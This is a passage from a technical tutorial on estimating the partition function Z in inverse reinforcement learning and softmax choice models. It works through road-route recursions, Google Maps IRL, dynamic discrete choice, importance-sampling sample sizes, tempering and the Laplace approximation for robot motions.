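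The error comes from valuing a turn only by its best continuation. Suppose a turn's value is instead its reward plus log Z at the junction it leads to, which accounts for every continuation. Multiplying the turn probabilities along a route then gives exactly the softmax over whole routes, because each intermediate Z appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator and cancels. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice research, describes this telescoping product.

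### When Z is infinite

Real streets contain loops, so the number of possible routes is infinite. Adding a one-minute road from D back to B in the small graph creates two three-minute loops, B-D-B and B-C-D-B. Each lap multiplies a route's weight by 1/8 and can follow either loop, so each further lap contributes a quarter as much as the one before. The total weight of all routes is therefore finite, and Z at A rises from 0.25 to 0.328.

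When there are loops, a single backward pass is not enough, because Z at B depends on Z at D and vice versa. One can repeat the pass until the values settle, or solve the equations together, since they are linear in Z. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) takes the second approach for the recursive logit, which is transport economists' name for essentially the same route model. A logit over listed paths would first require choosing a finite set of paths, and the probabilities would depend on that choice.

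A lower θ means the driver cares less about time. The two loops together multiply the weight by 2exp(−3θ) per lap, and this factor reaches 1 when θ falls to (log 2)/3, about 0.23. At or below that value, Z is infinite even though every road takes time, because the number of routes grows fast enough with length to offset their lower weights.

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) met this problem in practice in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, when their training loss jumped as the rewards came close to zero. They proved that, in general, the loss is finite if the largest eigenvalue of a matrix is below 1 and infinite if it is above 1. The matrix holds the weights of all the roads between junctions other than the destination, and its largest eigenvalue is roughly the factor by which total weight grows with each extra road. They also showed that the error in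 the repeated backward pass shrinks at each step in proportion to an eigenvalue ratio. As Z approaches the point of divergence, this ratio approaches 1 and the recursion converges more slowly.

The best-fitting weights always give a finite Z, as Ziebart and colleagues point out, because the observed drivers reached their destinations. But a search for those weights can try others that make Z infinite. Barnes and colleagues avoided this with careful starting values, step sizes and stopping rules. On networks without loops, Z is always finite, and *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) shows that its estimation problem always has a solution there. That method treats the value equations as constraints and searches for θ and the values together.

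### Random outcomes and the corrected algorithm

A driver's choice of turn determines the next road, but in many problems the result of an action depends partly on chance. Ziebart and colleagues extended their model by multiplying each path's weight by the probability of the chance events along it. They presented this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. In the extended model, the backward pass averages Z over the possible outcomes of each action.

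This average can make the agent look reckless. Suppose a bridge is open half the time. The driver has no further cost if it is open and faces a detour costing 10 if it is closed. A safe road always costs 2. The average Z for the bridge is about 0.50, against exp(−2) = 0.14 for the safe road, so the driver in this model chooses the bridge with probability 0.79. The bridge's expected cost is 5, so a softmax on expected costs would give it a probability of only 0.05. The path model gives extra weight to lucky outcomes, as if the driver had chosen them. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* therefore distinguishes it from the later maximum causal entropy model, which averages log Z. The two models coincide when outcomes are certain.

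In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) justified the path model exactly by showing that, of all the path distributions that match the observed features, it is the closest in KL divergence to the environment's own dynamics. They also found that the published algorithm miscalculates the model's expected features, because its forward pass uses the environment's true transition probabilities, whereas the model makes favourable outcomes more likely.

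Their counterexample is an environment where every action leads to every state with equal probability. The 2008 algorithm computes equal expected visits to all states, whatever their rewards, but under the path model the agent visits high-reward states more often. The corrected algorithm multiplies the total weight of all paths into a transition, the weight of the transition itself and the total weight of all paths out of it, then divides by Z. Its results match the path model, although that model is an odd description of an agent that has no influence over where it goes.

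Snoswell and colleagues compared the algorithms on FrozenLake, a 16-square grid on which moves slip at random. They measured how much value an agent would lose by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. With 50 demonstrations, this loss was 55 for the exact algorithm, 634 for the 2008 version and 597 for a 2010 revision. They also padded all paths to the same length with a dummy state, which made the computing time proportional to the length of the longest path instead of its square.

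They then fitted 13,551 taxi trips in Porto, where the exact algorithm predicted routes better than a shortest-path rule. The 2008 algorithm and a model with random weights each matched only around a tenth as much of the distance as the exact algorithm. Chance outcomes cannot explain the 2008 algorithm's failure, because a given turn in the Porto network always has the same result. The Pittsburgh experiment had not shown this failure, but it used the restricted class of routes.

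### Google Maps

In *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues at Google Research applied the method to the world's road network, with 200 million states and 110 million training trips. Each gradient step needs a new backward and forward pass for every trip in the batch, and the features of the full network do not fit in the fast memory of their processors. They split the world into regions and trained a separate model for each. A region has to contain every reasonable route between a trip's start and end, so it cannot be smaller than a metropolitan area.

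Within a region, they merged segments that offer no choice of turn and split junctions with many exits, which made training 2.7 times faster with almost no effect on route quality. They also started the recursion from the weight of the best route from each junction, which ordinary shortest-path software finds quickly. In the small graph without loops, the best route from A has weight 1/16 and Z is 1/4, so this starting value is too low but closer to Z than zero is. On real maps, starting from these weights made training 16% faster.

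Z shrinks exponentially with distance from the destination, so a solver that is accurate near the destination can be useless far from it. A standard eigenvalue solver even returned negative values of Z for distant junctions. Barnes and colleagues therefore did the recursion in logarithms. Solving the forward pass directly as linear equations was faster on graphs of up to about 10,000 junctions but gave no benefit beyond that. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) states that solving linear equations is more efficient than repeated passes on large networks but generally does not work with nonlinear models.

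Their main innovation, receding horizon inverse planning, runs the full recursion for only the first H steps and assumes the driver takes the best route after that. It becomes maximum margin planning when H = 0, the junction softmax when H = 1, and maximum entropy when H is unlimited, so it covers the main models from the Pittsburgh comparison. The next table gives the percentage of driving trips in nine test cities where the predicted route exactly matched the real one. The columns are three reward models of increasing detail.

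| Method | Linear in road features | One parameter per road | Neural network plus one per road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin (H = 0) | 42.4 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
| Junction softmax (H = 1) | 45.2 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| Receding horizon | 45.5 | 49.3 | 50.3 |
| Maximum entropy (H unlimited) | 45.2 | 49.2 | 50.1 |

A more detailed reward improved accuracy far more than a more complete sum over routes. The parameters for individual roads could also correct map errors, such as a street in Nottingham wrongly marked as private because of a gate that is never closed. Label bias seems to matter little for predicting the single best route, since the junction softmax came within 0.2 points of maximum entropy. The receding horizon beat the next-best method by only 0.23 points for driving and 0.18 for two-wheelers (p = 0.051 and 0.122). Its saving in computing time was clearer, since in a separate comparison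 H = 10 gave the best accuracy and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may weigh many routes for the near part of a trip and simplify the rest.

The final driving model used 1.4 years of GPU time. Worldwide, 49.6% of its routes were exact matches, compared with 42.8% for travel times plus hand-tuned penalties, a relative gain that Barnes and colleagues report as 15.9%. For two-wheelers the relative gain was 24.1%, measured only in the nine cities. Serving a route to a user does not require Z, because the most probable route is the one with the highest reward.

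### The soft value function in economics

Economists had a closely related model two decades before the taxi study. In 1987 John Rust extended McFadden's work on single choices to people who choose repeatedly and look ahead, a field now called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the connection. The economists' model uses the Gumbel derivation of softmax, with fresh noise at every step that the agent can see and the observer cannot. Before the agent sees the noise, the soft Bellman equation gives the value of being in state s as

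V(s) = log of the sum over actions of exp(reward + γ × expected V of the next state),

where γ (gamma) is the discount on future reward. If outcomes are certain and γ is 1, taking exponentials of both sides gives the recursion for Z. The soft value V(s) is therefore log Z(s).

In the small graph without loops, log Z at A is −2 log 2, equivalent to a two-minute drive, although every route takes at least four minutes. The expected trip takes 4.25 minutes, and the entropy of the route choice is worth 2.25 minutes to this driver, which leaves two. This agrees with Pitis's result that log Z is the value of a menu of options.

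Rust's original estimation method solves for V again at every trial θ, as the taxi algorithm does. In 1993 Hotz and Miller showed how to avoid this by reading differences in value from the observed choice probabilities. On a road graph, the formula for turn probabilities rearranges to

reward of a road = log P(turn) + log Z(near end) − log Z(far end).

An observer with enough trips can estimate P(turn) from how often drivers make each turn. Setting every reward equal to log P(turn) reproduces their behaviour exactly and makes Z equal to 1 everywhere, because the turn probabilities at each junction sum to one. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that this pseudo-reward is enough to compare two policies in the same environment. This pseudo-reward does not identify the drivers' actual rewards,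 because many other values of log Z would fit the same behaviour.

Recovering the costs requires an extra assumption, such as a known reward for one action in each state. Suppose the observer knows that C→D and D→E each cost log 2, and sees two-thirds of the drivers at C turn towards D. Then Z at D is 1/2, and the formula gives Z at C as 3/8. The other third go straight to E, so the observer can calculate that road's reward without trying any values of θ. It is log(1/3) + log(3/8) = log(1/8), which matches the road's true cost of three minutes.

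*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) turns this into a general method. A classifier estimates the probability of each action, and regressions then solve one linear equation for the values. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) presents another estimator that needs neither an inner planning loop nor an estimate of how actions lead to new states.

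These methods suit road networks less well, because the probability of a turn depends on where the driver is going. A table of turn probabilities for every destination grows with the square of the number of road segments, whereas one set of road rewards works for all destinations. Barnes and colleagues chose to learn rewards for this reason.

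## A sharply peaked constant: how many samples an estimate needs

Texts and robot motions have no underlying road network, so no recursion sums their weights. An observer can still estimate Z by drawing options at random and averaging their weights, exp(βR). For an option set of known size, Z is that size times the average weight. If the options come from a prior policy, as in the model of Ortega and colleagues, Z is the average weight itself, and we use that definition here.

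Suppose the rewards of randomly drawn options follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β = 10. The average weight is then exp(β²/2), so log Z is exactly 50 and we can check any estimate against it. Multiplying the bell curve by exp(10R) gives another bell curve of the same width, centred on 10. A softmax agent therefore picks options with rewards near 10, and 95% of Z comes from rewards between 8 and 12, but only about one random draw in 10¹⁵ has a reward above 8.

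### What a thousand draws give

The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is typically about 3.2, and its weight is e³². The other 999 draws add little, so the average weight is about e³²/1,000, or e²⁵. The true value of Z is about e⁵⁰, so this estimate is too low by a factor of about e²⁵, or 72 billion. Larger samples improve it slowly.

| Draws | Typical largest reward | Typical estimate of log Z (true value 50) |
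|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 25 |
| 1 million | 4.8 | 35 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 | 40 |

The estimate of Z is nonetheless unbiased, meaning that its average over endless repetitions is exactly Z. Very rare, very large overestimates balance the usual underestimates. A sample of 1,000 options gives an overestimate only if it contains a reward of about 5.7 or more, which happens in roughly one in 150,000 such samples. If a sample included an option with a reward of 10, the estimate would be e⁴³ times too large.

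The log-likelihood contains log Z, and the estimate of log Z is biased downwards. The logarithm is concave, so the average of the logarithm of an estimate is below the logarithm of its average. This bias is negligible when the estimates of Z vary by a few per cent, but here the bias in log Z is about 25.

The error depends on how widely the rewards vary, so it does not cancel when the observer compares reward functions. For a second reward function whose rewards have a tenth of the spread, log Z is 0.5, and 1,000 draws estimate it to within about 0.04. The observer then overstates the probability of a choice by a factor of e²⁵ under the first reward function and hardly at all under the second. As a result, the inference will favour reward functions that give a few rare options very high rewards.

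The gradient has the same problem if we estimate its expectation from the same draws. The expected reward under the model is 10, but the average reward of the 1,000 draws, weighted by exp(10R), is about 3.

### Two criteria for the sample size

The usual way to choose a sample size is to calculate the variance. For a single draw, the variance of the weight divided by the square of its mean is exp(β²) − 1. Averaging n draws divides this by n. With β = 10, it takes about e¹⁰⁰ draws, or 2.7 × 10⁴³, to bring the standard deviation of the estimate down to Z.

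Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, show that sample sizes based on the variance are often far larger than necessary. The proposal is the distribution that supplies the draws, and L is the KL divergence of the proposal from the softmax distribution P, which is the average under P of log(P/proposal). They prove that about exp(L) draws are necessary and sufficient if the log ratio stays fairly close to its average. In our case the log ratio is 10R − 50. The average reward under P is 10, so L is 50 and the threshold is e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹ draws.

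Both criteria average the same ratio under P, but the variance uses the ratio itself and the KL divergence uses its logarithm. As Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond exponential tilting*, taking the logarithm reduces the influence of rare, very large weights. In our case, nearly all the variance comes from options with rewards above 18, which supply less than 10⁻¹⁵ of Z, so a sample that misses them can still give an excellent estimate.

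| β | log Z | Draws by the KL criterion, exp(β²/2) | Draws by the variance criterion, exp(β²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 90 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 270,000 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10⁴³ |

Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, used several measures of distance between distributions to derive lower limits on the number of draws needed, and tabulated the limits for this pair of bell curves at small β. At β = 3.5, the limit is 217 draws by KL divergence and about 10,000 by a measure equivalent to the variance. The second figure is too low because Sanz-Alonso estimated the measure from 10⁸ random draws, which were too few. Its exact value is exp(β²) − 1, which gives a limit of about 170,000. The measure is an average of squared weights, and most of that average comes from rewards near 7, but the largest of 10⁸ draws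 is usually below 6.

### How sharp the threshold is

The theorem has a lower and an upper part. In our case, the lower part guarantees that an estimate from 1,000 draws has at most about a 3% chance of reaching half of Z. The true chance is about one in 100,000.

The upper half is much looser, and Chatterjee and Diaconis say that they did not try to find the best error bounds. With e⁹⁰ draws, their bound still allows an average error of 30%. Li and colleagues note that one can drop a square root from the bound when estimating the total itself, as with Z. The bound then guarantees an average error below 5% with the same e⁹⁰ draws.

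*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for the estimate to converge as a problem grows harder. The estimate converges to the true value if and only if the ratio P/proposal of an option drawn from P, divided by the number of samples n, shrinks to zero. If this quantity is above 1 for some option, drawing that option even once pushes the estimate above Z, so a sample either misses the option or overestimates Z.

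At n = e⁵⁰, such options supply half of Z. Their share falls to 16% at e⁶⁰ and 2% at e⁷⁰. The estimate therefore first reaches the right order of magnitude at e⁵⁰ draws, but an accurate estimate takes closer to e⁷⁰. Beh and colleagues prove more generally that if the log ratio's fluctuations have no upper limit, log n must exceed L by much more than their typical size, which is 10 here.

A sample below the threshold can look large enough. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, studied estimates of rare-event probabilities and found that when a sample is too small, it effectively estimates the probability of a smaller event inside the intended one. The variance computed from the draws may look normal because the draws with huge weights have not appeared. The same happens with Z. A standard error computed from the draws can never exceed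 the estimate, so an analyst with 1,000 draws would report an uncertainty of at most 100% on a number that is 72 billion times too small.

### The figure of 10⁴⁰

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) state in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that estimating Z for a language model can take about 10⁴⁰ samples per prompt. In their example, which is the case worked here, the options are texts drawn from a reference model, the rewards are standard normal, and the KL weight λ is 0.1, so β = 10.

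Their derivation uses the variance criterion. They approximate the standard deviation of the estimated log Z by the square root of (exp(β²) − 1)/n, and conclude that n must be about e¹⁰⁰, which is closer to 3 × 10⁴³ than to 10⁴⁰. The KL criterion gives 5 × 10²¹ for the same texts, smaller by a factor of e⁵⁰. Nobody can sample that many texts for one prompt either, so their conclusion that direct estimation is hopeless holds under both criteria.

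The formula is an approximation for n much larger than e¹⁰⁰, as Matrenok and colleagues state, and it is inaccurate for practical sample sizes. For 1,000 texts, it gives log Z a standard deviation of about 10²⁰, but real estimates would differ from one sample to the next by only three or four, and nearly all would be about 25 too low.

Both sample sizes also depend on the bell curve continuing out to rewards of 10. Matrenok and colleagues argue that any distribution with an unlimited right tail has the same problem or a worse one. But if no text could score above 4, log Z would be 29.3 and L would be 9.2, so the threshold would fall to about 9,000 draws. A few thousand sampled rewards, the largest of them between 3 and 4, cannot show whether the curve continues to 10 or stops at 4. Matrenok and colleagues avoid having to estimate the tail by transforming the reward so that its distribution,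 and therefore Z, is known exactly.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the same average from a proposal that produces the important options more often. Write P₀(x) for the prior policy's probability of option x and q(x) for the proposal's. Multiplying and dividing each term of Z by q(x) gives

Z = sum of P₀(x) exp(βR(x)) = sum of q(x) × [P₀(x) exp(βR(x)) / q(x)].

The right-hand side is the average of the bracketed weight over draws from q, so the observer estimates it by drawing options from q and averaging their weights. The identity holds for any q that gives positive probability to every option with positive P₀.

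In our case, if the proposal is a bell curve of rewards with standard deviation 1 and centre m, a draw with reward R has weight exp((10 − m)R + m²/2), and L falls from 50 to (10 − m)²/2. With m = 7, the threshold is 90 draws, the same as for plain sampling at β = 3. With m = 9, 1,000 draws give log Z to within 0.04. With m = 10, every draw has a weight of exactly e⁵⁰, so one draw is enough.

That last proposal is P itself, which is the ideal proposal in general. But computing its weights requires the probability q(x), which depends on Z, the quantity the observer is trying to find. In practice, the observer either trains a proposal or builds one near the suspected peak, for instance around a person's demonstration of a task.

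With a good proposal, the number of samples needed can be almost independent of the size of the option set. Chatterjee and Diaconis give the example of counting the routes across a square grid that never head backwards. This count is Z at β = 0, with routes as the options. A coin toss at each junction chooses between the two directions until the route reaches one of the far edges, after which the rest of the route is forced. A route that takes T tosses has probability 2⁻ᵀ, so the average of 2ᵀ over random routes estimates the number of routes. The number of samples needed grows only with the square root of the grid's side. For the 30-by-30 street grid with its 10¹⁷ routes, exp(L) is between 2 and 3.

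Moving the proposal to the peak is not always enough. Li and colleagues studied the probability of a rare event in a system driven by random noise, which is a constant of the same kind as Z. The standard method shifts the centre of the noise to the most likely path to the event. They prove that the number of draws this method needs still grows without limit as the noise shrinks, because the shifted distribution has the wrong shape near the boundary of the event. A bounded number of draws suffices if the proposal matches the curvature of the boundary and the rate at which probability falls off beyond it. The variance and KL criteria agree on both rates and differ only in the constants. The method assumes that the event has a single dominant way to happen, and without one the shift can do worse than plain sampling.

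### Effective sample size and its blind spot

The weights themselves give some warning of a poor estimate. The effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size equals n when all n weights are equal and 1 when a single draw has all the weight. With 1,000 plain draws in our example, it is usually between 1 and 2, a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable. With the proposal centred on 9, it is about 370.

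Sanz-Alonso recommends a version that divides n by exp(KL), where KL is the KL divergence of equal weights from the actual weights. It suits problems where the variance is infinite but the KL divergence is finite. For the proposal centred on 9, it gives about 610. An equivalent quantity, the entropy of the normalised weights, has been used since 2008 to check adaptive importance sampling, according to *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026).

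Chatterjee and Diaconis propose another check, the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated samples. They tried it on a problem studied by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had estimated that about 1.6 × 10²⁴ paths cross a 10-by-10 grid without visiting the same point twice. The largest weight averaged more than a fifth of the total with 1,000 random paths, but a negligible share with 100,000. Knuth had noticed huge fluctuations as he sampled, but an exact count later showed that his estimate was surprisingly accurate.

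All of these checks examine only the options in the sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample, restated here in terms of rewards. Of a million options, one has a reward of 1.38 and the rest have a reward of 0. At β = 10, that one option's weight is about a million, so it supplies half of Z. A random sample of 1,000 misses it 99.9% of the time. When it does, all the sampled weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum possible, but the estimate is half the true value. If the option's reward were 3, the same sample would give an estimate that is too low by a factor of ten million, and the effective sample size would still be 1,000.

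A proposal fitted to only one peak of a two-peaked distribution fails in the same way. The draws around that peak have similar weights, so the effective sample size is high, and nothing in them reveals the other peak. A high effective sample size is therefore only weak evidence that an estimate is good, although a low one is good evidence that it is bad.

### Proposals that are too narrow

A proposal can have the right centre and still give an infinite variance. Suppose it is centred on 10, as P is, but has half of P's variance. Far from the centre, the proposal's probability falls so much faster than P's that the weights grow without limit, and the average of their squares is infinite. Sanz-Alonso gives the general rule that, for bell curves with a common centre, the variance is infinite when the target's variance is at least twice the proposal's.

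The same proposal is excellent by the KL criterion. Its L is only 0.15, so most samples of moderate size give a good estimate. But an occasional draw from the edge has an enormous weight, and the variance is infinite, so standard errors mean little. A proposal with twice P's variance has a similar L, 0.10, but its relative variance is only 0.15 per draw, so 1,000 draws give Z to within about 1.2%. When in doubt, it is safer to make the proposal too wide than too narrow.

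Beh and colleagues found this tension in a standard test problem, estimating the probability that a normal variable exceeds a high threshold. Sampling from the bell curve with the smallest L gives an estimate that converges as long as the number of draws grows, however rare the event. But this curve narrows as the threshold rises, so its weights have ever heavier tails. The researchers conjecture that plain sampling may converge faster once there are enough draws for it to work too.

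### Raising β in steps

Tempering splits the problem into easy ones. Choose a sequence of values from β₀ = 0 up to the β of interest, and write Z(β) as a product of ratios:

Z(β) = Z(β₀) × Z(β₁)/Z(β₀) × Z(β₂)/Z(β₁) × …

Z(0) is 1, because every weight is 1 at β = 0. Each ratio is an average that a sample can estimate:

Z(βₖ₊₁)/Z(βₖ) = the average of exp((βₖ₊₁ − βₖ)R) under the softmax model at βₖ.

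In our case the rewards at any β follow a bell curve centred on β. If we go from β = 0 to β = 10 in ten steps of size 1, the logarithms of the ratios are 0.5, 1.5, and so on up to 9.5, and they add up to 50. Each step is as easy as estimating Z at β = 1 by plain sampling. With 1,000 exact draws per step, the relative variance of each ratio is (e − 1)/1,000, or 0.0017. The ten variances add up to 0.017, whose square root is 0.13, so the method gives log Z to within about 0.13. Taking all 10,000 draws at β = 0 would typically give an estimate of about 29 instead of 50.

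The number of steps affects the error most when there are too few. With 10,000 draws in total, two steps fail, because each raises β by 5 and so needs about 270,000 draws. Five steps give an error of 0.37, and twenty give 0.11. As the number of steps goes to infinity, the error approaches 0.10 and tempering becomes the method of adding up the expected reward as β rises.

An error of 0.13 may still be too large. If the observer has seen 100 choices from the same option set, the log-likelihood contains 100 × log Z(θ), so the error grows to 13. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 170 million draws for each θ, unless the observer reuses the same draws for every θ, so that part of the error cancels when reward functions are compared.

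*Optimal Simulated Annealing for Partition Function Estimation* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves how many draws tempering needs for finite option sets where every reward is either 0 or at least 1. Let Q be the ratio of the constants at the two ends of the range of β. Estimating Q in a single jump can take a number of draws proportional to Q. The paper's method needs a number proportional to log Q times the logarithm of the expected reward at the highest β, divided by the square of the permitted relative error. In early versions of tempering, the number grew with the square of log Q. The new schedule takes its shortest steps near the highest β, and it fixes all the β values in advance so the draws can run in parallel. The paper also proves that over a broad range of problems no method can reduce the number of draws by more than a constant factor.

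### When the intermediate distributions are hard to sample

All these results assume exact draws from the softmax model at every β. In our example these draws are easy to simulate, because a computer can generate a reward from a bell curve centred on 9. But an observer has to find an actual option with such a reward, and only about one option in 10¹⁹ scores above 9.

The usual way to draw the samples is MCMC, which works if good options are close to slightly better ones, so that the random walk can move to better options as β rises. Small errors in the draws do little harm. Guo and colleagues show that if each of N draws comes from a distribution that differs from the right one by at most δ/N in the probability of any event, the method's chance of success changes by at most δ.

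If the best options are isolated, the walk may never find them. In the set of a million options where one has a special reward of 1.38, a walk that proposes options at random reaches that option about once in a million steps, whatever β is. If the walk misses it, every estimated ratio is exactly 1 and the estimate is again half of Z, with no sign of an error. The special option's share of Z rises from 20% at β = 9 to 80% at β = 11, and this transition is more abrupt in larger sets. Physicists call a sudden jump in the expected reward a first-order phase transition, and the version of Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem for large systems excludes such jumps at the β of interest.

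Annealed importance sampling, which Neal introduced in 2001, does not need exact draws. *The Hidden Markov Ising Model with Exogenous Covariates* (2026) describes it as using a Markov chain to find a good proposal when the choice is not obvious. Each chain starts from an option drawn at β = 0. Each step multiplies the chain's running weight by exp((βₖ₊₁ − βₖ)R) for its current option, then makes an MCMC move at the new β. Many chains run in parallel, as in *Characterization of Phase Transitions with the Annealed Importance Sampling Algorithm* (2026), and the average of their final weights estimates Z.

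This average is unbiased however badly the chains move, but as we have seen, an unbiased estimate can still be a poor one. If the chains do not move at all, the factors for each chain multiply to exp(10R) for its starting option, and the method reduces to plain sampling. If every move is as good as a fresh draw, a hundred steps of 0.1 give log weights with a standard deviation of 1, and 1,000 chains give log Z to within 0.04. Ten steps of 1 would be too few here, because the random errors from all the steps accumulate within each chain before the chains are averaged.

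The amount of computation the chains need depends on the shape of the distribution. *Convergence of Langevin AIS for multimodal distributions* (2026) bounds this amount for distributions with several peaks, where the chains follow the slope of the reward with added noise. The bound grows as a power of β. Running the same kind of chain directly at the final β takes computation that grows exponentially with β, because the chain gets stuck on one peak. In *Complexity Analysis of Normalizing Constant Estimation* (2025), the main source of computation for distributions with complicated shapes is the distance the intermediate distributions must move along the path, which forces the algorithm to take very small steps.

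### Rejection sampling and the cost of a high β

An agent that chooses by softmax faces a similar sampling problem if it draws and rejects candidates as Ortega and colleagues describe. It accepts a candidate with probability exp(β(R − R\*)), where R is the candidate's reward and R\* is the highest attainable reward. This probability averages Z/exp(βR\*) over all candidates, so the agent needs exp(βR\*)/Z tries on average.

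If the best option in our case has a reward of 12, this is e¹²⁰/e⁵⁰ = e⁷⁰, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰ tries for one choice. Yet in the simulation by Ortega and colleagues, the number of tries grew only in proportion to β, because good options were much more common. Their policies had rewards between 0 and 1, and one in twenty was within 0.1 of the best. When many options are nearly optimal, the search takes relatively few tries even at a high β.

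Lowering R\* makes acceptance more likely, but the choices no longer follow the softmax model. An agent that set R\* to 3.2, the best reward in its first 1,000 candidates, would always accept a candidate above 3.2 and so treat rewards of 4 and 10 as equally good.

Adaptive Agents' *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs* suggests a remedy for language models that combines rejection sampling with tempering. At a small β, the model accepts candidates easily. The developer trains the model on the accepted texts, uses the result as the new prior, and repeats until its texts pass the acceptance test at the intended β. With ten steps of size 1 and R\* = 12, the first step takes about 99,000 tries per accepted option and the last takes about 12. Getting one accepted option at every step takes about 156,000 tries in total, instead of 10³⁰. This calculation assumes each retrained model exactly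 matches the softmax distribution at its β. A real model learns from a limited number of accepted texts, and any kind of good text missing from them becomes harder to find at the next step.

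## Robot motions: a Gaussian at the demonstration, and learned sampling

If a robot arm has seven joints and receives new torques 20 times a second, a five-second motion consists of 700 numbers, and Z is an integral over 700 dimensions. The backward recursion that works on a road map needs a finite set of states, and dividing each of the arm's seven angles and seven velocities into only ten intervals would give 10¹⁴ states. Random sampling works no better, because almost no random motion does anything useful.

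A demonstration makes Z easier to estimate. If the person is reasonably good at the task, the demonstrated motion lies near a peak of exp(R), and much of Z may come from motions close to it. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, fitted a Gaussian at the demonstration and used its integral as Z. Other researchers trained a sampler to find good motions.

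### The Laplace approximation

Suppose first that a motion is a single number u, and let β be 1, as in most of this literature. Levine and Koltun replace the reward with a parabola that matches it at the demonstrated u. For any other motion v,

R(v) ≈ R(u) + g(v − u) − ½h(v − u)².

Here g is the slope of the reward at u, and h measures how sharply the reward curves downwards there (it is minus the second derivative). Completing the square gives

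R(v) ≈ R(u) + g²/(2h) − ½h(v − u − g/h)².

The parabola peaks at a distance g/h from the demonstration and is g²/(2h) higher there. Its exponential is a bell curve, so the integral is

Z ≈ exp(R(u) + g²/(2h)) × √(2π/h).

Dividing exp(R(u)) by this and taking the logarithm gives the Laplace approximation to the log-likelihood:

log P(u | θ) ≈ −g²/(2h) + ½ log h − ½ log 2π.

R(u) has cancelled, so only the slope and the curvature at the demonstration matter. For a motion of d numbers, the slope becomes a vector g and the second derivatives form a matrix H. The formula is then

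log P(u | θ) ≈ ½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (d/2) log 2π,

where |−H| is a determinant. (Levine and Koltun's final formula omits the minus sign inside the determinant, but the line before it has one.)

The first term is minus the reward the person could have gained by moving to the top of the parabola. It penalises any reward function under which a small change would have improved the motion. The second term favours a steep peak, under which the demonstration is much better than nearby motions. Without it, a flat reward would fit perfectly, because no change could improve any motion. The last term is the same for every θ.

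The first two terms change in opposite directions as the reward gets steeper. For example, suppose the reward is −½k(u − m)², where m is the best value and k the steepness, and the person misses m by 0.1. The log-likelihood is then −0.005k + ½ log k plus a constant, which is highest at k = 100. If the person had missed by 0.2, the best fit would be k = 25.

### One joint

Suppose the motion is the final angle u of one joint, the reward R is cos u, and β = 10. Z is then a standard integral, about 17,700, so we can check the approximation against the exact value. The table gives the slope and curvature of βR, and its last two columns are logarithms of probability per radian.

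| Demonstrated angle | g | h | Laplace | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 30° | −5 | 8.7 | −1.28 | −1.12 |
| 60° | −8.7 | 5 | −7.6 | −4.8 |
| 80° | −9.8 | 1.7 | −28.6 | −8.0 |
| 120° | −8.7 | −5 | undefined | −14.8 |

The approximation is excellent at the peak but poor at 60°, where it underestimates the demonstration's probability by a factor of 17 because the fitted parabola rises much higher than the cosine. Beyond 90° the reward curves upwards, so the parabola has no peak and the area under its exponential is infinite.

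If the reward is quadratic in the controls, the approximation is exact wherever the demonstration lies. This holds when the robot's dynamics are linear and the reward is quadratic in the states and controls, a standard problem in control engineering called the linear-quadratic regulator.

For other rewards, the approximation is more accurate when the peak is sharper. With the demonstration at 0°, the approximate Z is 14% too low at β = 1, 1.3% too low at β = 10 and 0.13% too low at β = 100. The error shrinks because, as β rises, nearly all of Z comes from a narrower range of angles, over which the cosine is almost a parabola. Random sampling, by contrast, needs far more draws as β rises.

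The approximation is accurate only when the demonstration is near the peak. If the demonstration is 60° away, the error in the parabola's height is 0.25β. A person who chose by softmax at β = 10 would end up more than 60° from the best angle only about once in 500 tries. But during fitting, the observer also tries values of θ that put the peak somewhere else, and for those the demonstration may be far from any optimum or even near a minimum.

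Levine and Koltun deal with valleys by adding an artificial feature that has no slope and curves downwards equally in every direction. They keep doubling its weight until the formula is defined for every demonstration, then gradually reduce the weight to zero during the fit.

### Several peaks

Suppose an arm can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and the person goes left. Under some θ, the best right-hand motion has a reward 5 higher than the best left-hand one. If the two peaks have the same shape, the softmax model gives the left side a probability of only 0.7%, which is strong evidence against this θ. The Laplace approximation misses this evidence because it includes only the left-hand peak in Z.

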